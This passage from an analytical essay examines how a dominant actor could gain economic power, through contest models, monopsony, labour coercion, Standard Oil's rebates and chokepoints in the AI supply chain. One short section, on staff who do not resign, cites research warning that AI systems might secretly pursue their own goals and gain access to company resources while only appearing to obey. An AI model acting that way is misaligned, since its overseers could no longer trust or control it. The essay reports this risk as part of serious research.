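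This perfect equality holds only if the poorer side has more than m/(m+2) of what the richer side has, which is a third when m is 1 and three fifths when m is 3. Below that level, the poorer side runs out of money before it can match its opponent. The table gives the results of the same model when one side starts with 160 and the other with 40, so the richer side has 80% of the resources. The poorer side spends everything it has on the fight in all three cases.

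| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side spends | Richer side's share of output | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 55% | 61 | 49 |
| 3 | 62 | 79% | 77 | 21 |
| 5 | 60 | 88% | 88 | 12 |

At the lowest level of decisiveness, the poorer side ends with more than it started with. The richer side increases its share only in the last row. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that the rich gain relative to the poor only if conflict is decisive enough. He thought the paradox helped explain why politics often redistributes income from rich to poor.

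Higher productivity can also weaken a side. If one side is four times as productive as the other, m is 1 and neither runs out of resources, the more productive side has only a one in three chance of winning. It gives up four times as many goods as its rival for each unit of resources it puts into fighting, so it fights less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see this as an explanation for why, through much of human history, the best rewards went to kings and warriors rather than to the people who produced the most.

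But there are several reasons to doubt that the paradox will protect ordinary people against a very rich actor. One is that the poorer side may sensibly give up. In the formula above, anyone who spends nothing loses everything, so everybody fights. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper also considers contests that depend on the difference in spending instead of the ratio, where a side that does not resist can keep something. In his numerical example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, while the second spends nothing and keeps a 7% share. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan 2025) uses the same kind of contest to study how power builds up over time. In that model, power can end up shared by all, held by a few or held by one. One way dictatorship can arise is that a single player outmatches the rest, who then have little incentive to build up power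 and for whom catching up would take more than it is worth to them.

A more serious problem is that the model treats each side as one person. The poorer side with 80 may be 80 people with 1 each. Anyone who contributes their unit to the common fight gives up all of it but shares the gain with 79 others, so most will be tempted to let the others contribute. Conflict within the group also uses up resources. *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* finds that which side benefits depends on how decisive the struggles within each group are, and that one group dies out once the conflict between the groups becomes decisive enough.

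Most disputes end without an open fight, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides could divide. If war destroyed a fifth of the 100 units in the first example, each side could expect 40 from fighting and 50 from dividing the goods peacefully. They would settle, but each would still have spent 50 on arms, because being well armed would get it more if talks failed. For the same reason, a legal department or a strike fund can be worth having even if it is never used.

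### If wealth were the only source of power

The models so far include elections, rulers or the costs of a fight. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) leaves out all three. In a pillage game, any group can rob a weaker group at no cost and with no risk of failure. In one version, a group's power is the total wealth of its members. Jordan found that some divisions of wealth are stable, so one actor does not always end up with everything.

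Suppose three people have 50, 25 and 25. The richest could rob either of the others if that person stood alone. But the richest would then have 75 and could rob the last person too. The last person can see this coming, so they side with the first victim from the start. The two sides then have 50 each, and a tie is not enough to take anything. The richest could take everything only after they had outgrown the other two combined, for example with 51 against 49.

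The balance is fragile. If three people hold 50, 30 and 20 units of wealth, the second can rob the third, and the richest loses nothing by letting it happen. The same division is stable in a related game, analysed in Jordan's *Majority rule with dollar voting* (2003), where robbers need more than half of all the wealth. The second person cannot rob the third alone, and joining the richest to do it is unsafe because any gain would give the richest more than half, enough to rob the second person next. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) acknowledges that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient division of wealth.

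A group's power can depend on its size as well as its wealth. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, describe a version called "strength in numbers", in which each member adds a fixed amount of power on top of their wealth. If one person owned everything and this fixed amount equaled 1% of total wealth, it would take 102 penniless people to overpower the owner. At 10%, it would take 12. An actor that wants to dominate a large population therefore benefits from moving disputes out of settings where power depends on the number of people, such as elections and strikes, and into settings where it depends on wealth.

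Pillage games assume perfect foresight and ignore the resources that fighting uses up, so they are a poor guide to how real struggles would go. They are more useful for showing what restrains the richest player when law does not. For that restraint to work, bystanders have to recognise that they could be next and act before the first victim falls. The Jagat Seths evidently did not recognise this when they backed the East India Company against the nawab.

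### What the actor has to see, and what others have to believe

All these mechanisms become much weaker if the actor cannot observe what people do, if nobody believes its promises and threats, or if its targets can commit to acting together.

Observing what people do matters most for votes and revolts. A buyer who pays for pivotal votes needs a record of each one, and a ruler has to know which group spoke first. Secrecy seldom hides all of this information. *Pivotal Patronage* (2009) considers a party that cannot see individual ballots but can see each precinct's totals and reward the most loyal precincts. Voters then have a reason to support the party to win the reward for their precinct, even when their votes are very unlikely to decide the election.

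It is hard to make the promise of a bribe credible, because no court will enforce it. Dal Bó argues that reputation can solve this problem. A big corporation may deal with one legislature after another for decades, and it has more to gain from being known to pay than from cheating once. Threats must be credible too. The firm in the wage example can hold the worker to 25 only if it really can make 70 without her, and a firm that is bluffing may have to give in if she walks out. Wealth makes both promises and threats more credible, since a rich actor can pay a large promised sum or withstand a long strike. An actor that can win a fight outright doesn't need others to believe its promises or threats.

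The legislators' example shows that good intentions and discussion may not be enough to make people act together. People also need something that deters them from breaking with the group, such as party discipline, a union with a strike fund or an enforceable contract, and it must be in place before the actor makes its offers. The actor has reason to prevent such arrangements. In the wage example, keeping employees from bargaining as a group would be worth up to 35 per worker to the firm.

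## How could a dominant actor coerce workers, and does automation change this?

Most large employers announce a wage, see who applies and pay everyone in the same job about the same, rather than haggling with each worker as the firm in the bargaining example did. Such a firm can still keep wages well below what its workers add to revenue if they have few other places to work. This is called monopsony. The East India Company enforced it on Bengal's weavers with canes and jails, but milder forms exist wherever changing jobs is hard.

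### What a monopsonist pays

The strength of a monopsony depends on how readily workers come and go when the wage changes. Economists call this the elasticity of labour supply, or e. If e is 3, a firm that cuts its wage by 1% loses 3% of its workers.

Suppose such a firm employs 100 people at $30 an hour. To attract one more, it must raise the wage by a third of 1%, or 10 cents. The new worker costs $30.10 an hour and the raise for the other 100 costs another $10, so the extra hour of work costs the firm about $40. The firm will hire her only if she adds at least that much to revenue, so it stops hiring when it is paying $30 for work worth about $40.

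The same reasoning gives a general formula. An extra worker costs the firm her own wage, w, plus a raise for everyone else that comes to w/e in total. The firm hires until this cost equals v, the value that one more worker adds:

w + w/e = v, so w = v × e/(1 + e)

Workers get 75% of the value they add when e is 3 and 50% when e is 1. The firm also hires fewer people than it would if it had to compete for them. In the example, it turns away someone who would add $35 an hour and would work for $31, because hiring her would mean paying the others more.

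None of this requires a threat. A mine may be the only employer in a valley because nobody else has come. By Zimmerman's test, its low wage is coercive only if the mine kept other employers away. Even then, workers can still leave, which limits the mine's power. If e is 1, the mine would lose about a tenth of its workers by cutting the wage another tenth. To pay less and keep them, it would have to make leaving worse.

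### Force as a substitute for pay

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer that coerces workers by spending money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusing a job worse for the worker, including armed guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour the employer. A worker who turns down the job gets what she could get elsewhere, minus whatever harm the employer can do to her for refusing. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. The employer sees only whether the work succeeds, so it pays a bonus for success and punishes failure.

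A threat that makes refusal worse for a worker by 10 lets the employer cut her bonus for success by 10. The employer saves this money only when she succeeds. If she works hard and succeeds nine times in ten, the threat saves 9 on average, compared with 5 if she works less hard and succeeds half the time. A threat that costs 7 to maintain is therefore worth making only if she works hard, so employers who want more effort use more force.

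Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that employers use more force against workers with worse alternatives. A desperate worker will accept harsher terms, so the employer demands more effort from her, which makes threats more profitable. If her outside option becomes worth 10 less, she loses more than 10, because the employer also uses more force. For similar reasons, a coerced worker is better off under a less productive employer, whereas free workers usually gain from a more productive one.

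In the model, a worker who escapes one coercive employer may end up with another. If the chance of this is 50% each time, she can expect to meet one more before she gets free, and if it is 90%, nine more. Force in one workplace therefore makes escape from all the others less attractive. Separate employers would ignore this benefit to other employers, but a single owner of all the workplaces would gain from it and so would have more reason to spend on force.

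These results rest on the assumption that employers cannot observe effort directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if an employer could dictate effort, the amount of force it used would not depend on the worker's alternatives. But the employer would have reason to use more force than when it cannot observe effort, because in their equations for this case a threat of 10 saves it the full 10 whether or not the work succeeds. Close monitoring, by AI or other means, could bring workplaces nearer to this case.

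Coercion can also hurt the employer. A worker who expects to be coerced has reason to learn skills that would help her leave, and to avoid becoming too valuable to her current employer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this as one reason forced labour is common in simple, exhausting work and rare in work that needs skill or care. They also show that the employer always gains less from coercion than the worker loses.

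### Do shortages free workers?

Scholars have long disagreed about whether a shortage of workers frees them or leads to their enslavement. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are more likely when labour is scarce, because free workers are expensive then. But some historians attribute the decline of serfdom in western Europe to the labour shortage after the Black Death.

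In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a shortage of workers can make coercion more or less profitable. Coercion becomes more profitable because the shortage raises the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort more valuable. But the shortage also raises the wages they could earn outside the employer's control, which has the opposite effect. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. In western Europe, peasants could escape to towns that needed workers. In eastern Europe, where serfdom tightened as the population fell, towns were few and weak, and western buyers wanted the region's crops. The model is a plausible explanation of this history, but the comparison does not test it because the two regions differed in many other ways.

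Evidence from industrial Britain comes closer to a test. Until 1875, workers there who broke their contracts could be criminally prosecuted under Master and Servant law. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, found that prosecutions increased when outside events raised the demand for labour by changing the prices of textiles, iron and coal. In these industries, the greater value of labour seems to have increased coercion by more than workers' better alternatives during a boom reduced it. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions.

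The law had been holding wages down, and employers needed no guards of their own because the courts enforced it. But wages also became more sensitive to changes in demand after the law was abolished, so it may have given workers some protection from slumps in return for part of their pay.

### A sole employer whose workers could leave

From 1899 to 1984 the United Fruit Company held a concession covering almost 9% of Costa Rica. It was the only employer there and required its workers to live on its land. In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) found that the company raised living standards, and that the gains lasted long after it had gone. Based on the reasoning so far, one would have expected the company to leave its workers poor.

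The company had chosen land that suited bananas, so comparing its land with the rest of the country would be misleading. In their 2020 draft of the paper, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten instead compared households close to a part of the concession's border that the legislature drew in 1904 to settle a dispute. That part roughly followed a river, with small deviations to avoid splitting existing plots, and the land on the two sides was otherwise much alike. In 1973, households on the company's side were 29% less likely to be poor, judged by their housing, sanitation, education and ability to consume. By 2011, 27 years after the company left, just over half of that gap had closed.

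The most likely cause is the company's spending on schools, hospitals and housing. Between 1947 and 1963 it spent an average of 23% more per pupil than the government did. Its internal reports show that it struggled to keep workers, as coffee growers elsewhere in Costa Rica paid well at harvest time. In the early 1920s one superintendent estimated that labourers in his division stayed less than two months on average, and a 1925 report concluded that the company had to "take an interest in our people" to keep them. The researchers also found that parts of the concession closer to good coffee land, where workers had better alternatives, were less poor in 2000 and 2011.

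Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten estimated United Fruit's effect on the whole of Costa Rica using a model of where people live and work. In the model, the company raised the country's welfare by 2.9%, but would have lowered it by 6% if workers had been half as mobile. The company still used its market power, paying workers largely in services and keeping cash wages low. These national figures depend on the model's assumptions and are much less certain than the comparison at the border. Neither the model nor the border comparison measures the company's effect on politics in the countries where it operated.

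United Fruit is therefore a poor example of what a sole employer can do to people who cannot leave. Costa Rican labourers could pick coffee for somebody else, so the company had to match what they would get there. Workers in colonial Peru's forced labour system and the Congo's rubber concessions had far less chance to move, and studies of those cases have generally found lasting damage. A firm's share of local jobs is a weak guide to its power over workers if they can find work elsewhere. But an actor that had outgrown all its rivals might own the other employers too. If United Fruit had owned the coffee farms, it would have had much less reason to build schools.

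### From exploitation to exclusion

Everything so far assumes that the employer wants people to work for it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, automation can make force less profitable by reducing what a worker's effort is worth to her employer, but it can also make force more profitable by reducing what anyone else would pay her. The danger of coercion could grow for a while, because people who do the tasks that machines cannot yet do might have few other jobs to go to while their effort is still valuable.

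If automation goes far enough, the employer no longer wants to employ the worker. In the model, this happens when the most she could add is worth less than her outside option plus the cost to her of making any effort. The employer then has no reason to threaten her or offer her anything, so the danger to her becomes exclusion from work rather than exploitation. Hale thought workers earned more than bare subsistence mainly because employers feared losing them, and an employer that can replace them has no such fear.

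Workers can be excluded without being coerced in the ordinary sense. A firm that stops recruiting makes no demand of the people it would have hired. They may still end up poor, and the owners of land and machines may still be entitled to turn them away. Zimmerman's question about how they came to have no alternative still applies, but the answer may be that thousands of firms each bought cheaper equipment.

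Strikes lose much of their force as well. In the bargaining example, workers raised their wage from 25 to 60 by acting together, because the firm could make nothing without them. If machines let the firm make 70 per worker even during a full strike, acting together gets them a wage of no more than 25. Workers the machines still depend on are an exception. A few technicians who could shut down an automated port might have more bargaining power than the hundreds of dockers it used to employ, until the owner found a way to replace the technicians too.

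Workers who expect AI to automate their jobs may already be asking for less. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. He asked workers how much guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to give up their job. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their work would accept less, by two to four percentage points for each standard deviation in how threatened they felt. This does not show that fear of AI lowers demands, since pessimistic people might both expect less and worry more about AI. The survey also did not measure actual pay negotiations.

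### Staff who do not resign

Workers can restrain their employer by refusing an order, warning outsiders or leaving. Skilled staff are also hard to coerce, if Acemoglu and Wolitzky are right about which kinds of work employers can effectively force people to do. An employer planning something its staff would not accept might find it easier to replace them than to coerce them.

AI companies have an unusually strong incentive to automate their own staff. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour. The paper reports that Google already used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024.

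Engineers who direct and review an AI's work can still object to what they see. If AI also took over the directing and reviewing, a handful of executives might run a large research effort that few other people knew about. Stix and colleagues warn that AI used only inside a company could help it gather enough power, undetected, to disrupt democratic institutions. They recommend, among other things, that companies tell selected government agencies what their systems can do and set up boards to oversee internal use. Such measures would give outsiders some of the knowledge that human staff now have, but not the staff's ability to stop work by walking out.

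An AI workforce might not be obedient. Stix and colleagues also worry that AI systems could secretly pursue their own goals while doing research for the company, and gain access to its resources. An employer could replace staff who might refuse its orders with systems that only appear to follow them, which might leave everyone else no better off.

### Can workers earn more from a smaller share?

Automation need not make workers poorer on average. The labour share in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and many people fear that AI will reduce it further and lower wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than lower them. The average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If automation raises output per hour from 100 to 130 and cuts the labour share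 from 60% to 50%, the average hourly wage rises from 60 to 65.

Whether automation that lowers labour's share of output also lowers wages depends on how much output rises. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling capital and labour doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation that lowers the share raises wages while the share is above that level, but wages can fall once it is below, and they reach zero if the share does. Using data from twelve rich countries, they estimate that the labour share was above the wage-maximising level in all of them. They attribute about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in the share.

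The estimates are weaker evidence than they look, because the simplest version of the formula behind them gives different answers depending on the unit used to measure capital. In that version, a lower labour share raises wages if the share multiplied by the natural logarithm of capital per hour worked is greater than 1. With a share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, the product is about 3.2, so wages rise. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, it becomes 0.2, whose logarithm is negative, and the formula implies that wages fall. The American data also end in 2019, before companies began using generative AI. Pay can rise while the labour share falls even if the estimates are wrong, but the estimates cannot establish that AI will have this effect.

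A more important limit for a dominant actor is that Autor and Kausik's argument assumes competition, as they state themselves. If the labour share falls because firms are using market power, they expect wages to fall too, with no productivity gain to make up for it. For example, a monopsonist that drives e, the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, down from 3 to 1 cuts pay from 75% to 50% of the value workers add. An average hourly wage also leaves out people who no longer have paid work.

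Workers may lose leverage even if their wages rise. Suppose that before automation, the worker whose pay went from 60 to 65 could stop all production by striking. For each hour of work she withheld, the owner lost 100 in output and saved 60 in wages, so the strike cost him 40. Suppose that after automation the machines can make 50 on their own. A strike now cuts output by 80, from 130 to 50, and saves the owner 65 in wages, so it costs him only 15. Her weaker threat may not matter much while other employers compete for her, but it matters a great deal if one of them later buys out the rest.

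Autor and Kausik accept that a falling labour share could have serious political consequences if workers own little of the capital. They compare such economies to mineral-rich countries, where a few people often control both the wealth and the government, although Norway has avoided this by investing its oil revenue in a fund that benefits most citizens.

### What would replace the wage?

Workers who cannot protect themselves by striking might ask legislators to protect them. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for what politicians were proposing about AI and work. Of the responses mentioned in the speeches, 55% involved encouraging AI and investing in it, 22% involved regulating or restricting it (including bargaining rights over workplace algorithms, bans, and taxes on replacing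 workers), and 21% involved training. Only 2% concerned compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income.

Parties of the radical left were the most likely to call for restrictions. Radical-right parties, which often do well among workers exposed to automation, mostly sided with the mainstream right in favour of adopting AI. This evidence comes from speeches rather than laws, and legislators may talk more about compensation once more people have lost their jobs. But in 2026, the subject of AI and work still came up in fewer than 1% of speeches. Workers may find it harder to win compensation later if they have already lost the ability to disrupt production.

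Money would also not replace everything that people get from work. In Jacobs's survey, most workers said they would leave their job if they could keep their full salary as a guaranteed income. But one in five said they would stay even if the guaranteed income were 120% of their salary, and this share was about the same among low, middle and high earners. Only 26% valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits. The others cared most about its purpose, the people they worked with or the status it gave them. People might act differently if the offer were real, but their answers suggest that many excluded workers would lose more than their pay.

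A guaranteed income could also create a new kind of dependence. An employer that fires a useful worker loses her work, which gives it a reason to hesitate. A dominant actor that paid an allowance to people whose work nobody needed would save money by stopping it. If it could do so at will, it could threaten them with the loss of their whole income. Income from people's own capital would be harder to take away, as long as the actor could not take over the capital as well.

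## How could it take over or direct other people's capital?

Owners of capital are usually harder to pressure than workers, because someone who owns a refinery, for example, can often sell it to somebody else or close it for a month and still afford food. A dominant actor that doesn't want to pay the owner's price can instead threaten rivals and then buy them, raise their costs, control an input they cannot replace, or finance them on terms that bind them. The Standard Oil Company combined several of these methods in 1872, when it bought most of the oil refineries in Cleveland, Ohio, in about three months.

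### An offer to the refiners of Cleveland

Cleveland's 26 refineries turned crude oil from western Pennsylvania into lamp fuel. Observatory's *The Rise of the Standard Oil Company*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of Standard Oil, puts the company's capacity in 1870 at 1,500 barrels a day. That was the most in the city, but only about 3% of Tarbell's figure for the whole country in 1872. A Standard executive later put the company's 1870 share at about 10%. By either estimate, the company was far from outgrowing its rivals.

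All the refiners depended on railways to bring in crude and carry refined oil to the coast. The railways published one rate but secretly refunded part of it to favoured customers. In January 1872 three railway systems signed contracts with the South Improvement Company that went much further than these rebates. John D. Rockefeller and his associates held 900 of the company's 2,000 shares.

Under these contracts, the published rate from Cleveland to New York would be $2 a barrel, and members would get 50 cents of it back. The company would also collect 50 cents, called a drawback, on every barrel an outsider shipped. If the members and an outsider each shipped 1,000 barrels, the outsider would pay $2,000. The members would pay $1,500 after the rebate and receive $500 from the outsider's freight, for a net cost of $1,000. The railways also agreed to send the company daily records of everyone's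 shipments.

Rockefeller approached his strongest competitor first. Kotani (1999) thinks a buyer who began with the weak refineries would have failed (*The Merger Movement of the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in Cleveland*). The competitor sold for $400,000, according to American Legal History's *History of Standard Oil*, and one of its partners became a Standard executive. Rockefeller then offered the other owners Standard shares or cash, at a value his own appraisers set. His brother Frank later testified that Standard's officers told owners their property would be "valueless" if they did not sell. Robert Hanna, who had paid $75,000 for his refinery, got $45,000. Another firm valued its refinery at $150,000 and sold it for about $65,000.

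At least 21 of the 26 Cleveland refineries sold, leaving Standard with over a fifth of the country's refining capacity. Whether Standard underpaid is disputed. Rockefeller thought he had been generous, the industry could refine three times as much oil as the wells produced, and most of Cleveland's refineries were reportedly losing money. But Hanna's firm had been earning about 30% a year.

Standard never had to carry out the threat. The new rates leaked in February, and oil producers and independent refiners responded with a boycott. Pennsylvania revoked the South Improvement Company's charter within about two months, according to Financial History (2012). On 25 March the railways publicly agreed to new rates that were supposed to apply to everyone. A refiner who had held out until then would still have been at a disadvantage, because Standard kept receiving a secret rebate of 25 cents a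 barrel, as Tarbell reports in a later chapter, *Laying the Foundations of a Trust* (Observatory).

### Was it just cheaper to serve?

By Zimmerman's test, Standard coerced the refiners if it helped to take away their option of staying in business on equal terms. Its defenders reply that the railways charged Standard less because Standard cost them less to serve. Klein (2012), in *The “Hub-and-Spoke” Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, observes that almost everyone now accepts that cheap freight was crucial to Standard's growth in the 1870s. The disagreement is over why the railways agreed to these low rates.

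Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, found some truth in the defence that the rebates reflected savings to the railways. One railway said that a guaranteed sixty carloads a day would let it run whole trains of oil and cut the round trip to New York from thirty days to ten. But Standard could fill those sixty cars only by adding other refiners' oil to its own, and nobody has shown that the rebates were in proportion to the savings. The payments Standard received on rivals' oil are even harder to explain as a reward for efficiency. Crane also notes that when Rockefeller urged owners to sell, he pointed to his railway contracts rather than his lower costs.

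Standard's lawyers argued that the contracts could not have frightened anyone into selling, because they never took effect and some purchases had begun before the railways signed. Crane answers that the terms were settled by late 1871 and that rumours of them were enough to frighten owners into selling. His answer seems right, since many sellers later said they had sold because of the railways.

### Why McGee thought price wars were a mistake

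Standard became notorious for another tactic, predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until its rivals fail and then raises its price. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that this rarely makes sense. If a firm with 75% of the market pushes the price a dollar a barrel below everyone's cost, it loses $75 for every 100 barrels sold, while its rivals together lose $25. The rivals can close their plants and wait for the price to rise. If they go bankrupt, somebody else can buy the plants cheaply and reopen them when it does.

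Buying rivals avoids the losses of a price war and brings monopoly profits at once. According to the government's case against it, Standard Oil acquired 123 refineries and dismantled at least 75. McGee searched the trial record and found no instance of Standard using price cuts to force out a rival refiner.

Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, replies that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, so he could not rule out that it had sold below cost. In one case, a former employee testified that a price war had driven a dealer in Paris, Illinois, out of business. A current employee denied it, and McGee did not investigate further. His article was still very influential. In 1986 the Supreme Court cited it, among other works, for the view that firms rarely try predatory pricing and even more rarely succeed.

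Leslie is persuasive about the evidence, but McGee's arithmetic still shows why a price war is an expensive way to remove one rival. The arithmetic is less convincing for a firm that sells in a hundred towns, because the firm might accept a loss in one town to frighten dealers in the other ninety-nine.

McGee left railway rebates out of his inquiry, although they gave Standard a much cheaper weapon than selling at a loss, which a firm does not have to do if it can raise its rivals' costs. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that Standard got this weapon by policing a cartel for the railways. The railways wanted to keep rates high, but each could gain by secretly undercutting the others. If a railway entitled to 27,500 barrels a month carried 32,500, Standard could move 5,000 barrels of its own to the other lines the next month, which would wipe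 out the gain. In return, the railways charged other refiners more, which helped Standard buy those refiners and kept newcomers out.

On this account, Standard had no independent market power in refining, and it lost its power over prices whenever the railway cartel broke down. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, calls this the dominant theory but thinks Standard's success is still not well understood. If Granitz and Klein are right, a firm that is not yet very large can take over an industry with the help of whoever controls something the whole industry needs.

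### Buying a rival before it exists

Some companies buy potential rivals to prevent future competition. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied thousands of drug projects and found that buyers were less likely to continue developing an acquired drug if it would have competed with one of their own, especially if they faced little other competition. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were meant to end the project. A disproportionate number of these deals fell just below the size at which American antitrust authorities would have examined them.

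This means more than nine in ten of the acquisitions had some other purpose. A killer acquisition also does not need to coerce the seller, who may be delighted with the price. It harms patients who would have had another drug to choose from, and they have no say in the sale.

### Contracts that each buyer signs alone

A firm can also keep rivals out by signing its customers to exclusive contracts. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) shows how customers might agree to this for almost nothing. Suppose 100 shops buy from one supplier. A cheaper competitor would save each shop $10, but it needs at least 60 customers to cover its costs. The supplier offers each shop $1 to promise not to buy from anyone else. Once 41 have signed, the competitor can't enter. A shop that expects the others to sign gains nothing by refusing, so it takes the dollar. The legislators who sold their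 votes for almost nothing were in much the same position.

The shops could avoid this outcome if they all expected each other to refuse. But Segal and Whinston (2000) showed that the supplier can succeed even then. It can offer $11 each to just 41 shops, which is more than any of them would save, for a total of $451. If keeping the competitor out is worth $8 a shop to the supplier, that is $800 in all, more than it pays. It may pay even less by approaching the shops one at a time, since each knows that the supplier can afford to sign up another shop instead.

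Suppliers, as well as customers, can sign such contracts. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes an allegation that in 1914 the aluminium company Alcoa signed contracts with electric utilities to stop them supplying its rivals, even though it bought no power from those utilities. But many exclusive contracts have innocent purposes, such as giving a supplier enough certainty to build a plant. They also work poorly against a few large customers, because each knows that its own signature matters.

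### Inputs that nobody else can supply

The railways had power over Cleveland's refiners because the refiners could not easily do without them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, looks for similar bottlenecks in the AI industry using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The last column of the table converts each score into the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it.

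| Layer, July 2026 | Largest share | Index | Equivalent suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
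| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Firms that sell AI models get most of the public attention but face more competition than their suppliers. The figure for model use is rough because it comes from one platform that routes requests to different models, and it doesn't show how few countries are involved. Counted by the developers' nationality, the index for frontier models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, and nearly all of the concentration is in the United States and China.

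The only supplier of something cheap can have a great deal of power, even if it earns relatively little money. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.9%, but the manufacturer could not make the chip without it. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

A supplier with a high score may still be unable to dictate terms. ASML, a Dutch company, needs chipmakers to buy its machines, and TSMC needs orders from firms that design chips. Either would suffer badly if it refused to supply its customers for long. The danger would be greater if one actor owned several layers of the supply chain or could do without the sales.

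### Money that comes with conditions

A lender can direct a business without owning it. Suppose a company owes 100, is worth 150 if it keeps running and would fetch 90 if broken up. When the loan falls due, the owners can borrow 100 elsewhere, repay it and keep a company worth 50 to them. If nobody else will lend, the old lender can break the company up, take the 90 and leave the owners with nothing. Both sides can do better by keeping the company running, which preserves another 60 of value. If they split that 60 equally, the lender gets 120 and the owners get 30. The lender could take the 20 above what it was owed in cash, or it could demand changes that cost the owners 20, such as dropping a product that competes with the lender's own.

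Suppliers of AI chips and computing often invest in their own customers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Critics call such arrangements circular because some of the money returns to the investors as sales. The announced sums can be misleading. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, mentions a report that a data centre deal between OpenAI and Nvidia came in $145 billion lower than first reported.

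An investor that also controls scarce chips could favour the customers it partly owns, and customers that have built their systems around one supplier may find it costly to leave. But Anthropic has also taken money from Amazon and Google, which compete with Microsoft to sell computing, so it does not depend on a single investor. The investors also depend on their customers, because if a customer failed they would lose both the value of their shares in it and their sales to it. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) warns that a downturn in AI would also hurt people who own no AI shares.

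### When a country depends on another country's suppliers

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when two states depend unequally on their trade, the less dependent one gains power over the other. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large one, but those goods make up only 2% of the large country's imports. Ending the trade would hurt both countries, but the small one far more. A large state can deliberately create this dependence by drawing a small country's trade towards itself, then use it later as leverage.

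Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger recently formalized the idea. In their model, as Akimitsu describes it, a dominant state coordinates threats across many economic relationships to extract concessions. Suppose, for example, that a country buys AI from two foreign firms. If one cut it off, it would lose only 2, because it could switch to the other, but if both did, it would lose 20. Each firm alone can threaten a loss of at most 2, while a government with authority over both, or a company that had bought both, could threaten the full 20.

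Britain was in roughly this position in June 2026, when the American government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Britain, which has no frontier model of its own, asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models were also held back, for twelve days. *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a committee of MPs warned in July that foreign powers could cut British scientists off from AI "at a whim".

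By August the British government was reviewing how losing access to frontier models would affect consumers and businesses. Kahn, citing the Financial Times, reports a concern that even short delays could lower productivity and leave companies more exposed to cyberattacks that use AI. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office wanted the review urgently and expected it to take only weeks. The government also pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for British AI.

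Building data centres in Britain will not be enough to secure its access to AI if foreigners control them. The country hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. The University of Surrey has published advice that Britain should seek guarantees of access from other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. In *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), Chatham House is less worried about access and expects physical and industrial limits to matter more to what Britain gains from AI. The harm from a cut-off would also depend on what remained available. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66% of the activity on the platform Akimitsu used, and Washington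 could not easily switch them off.

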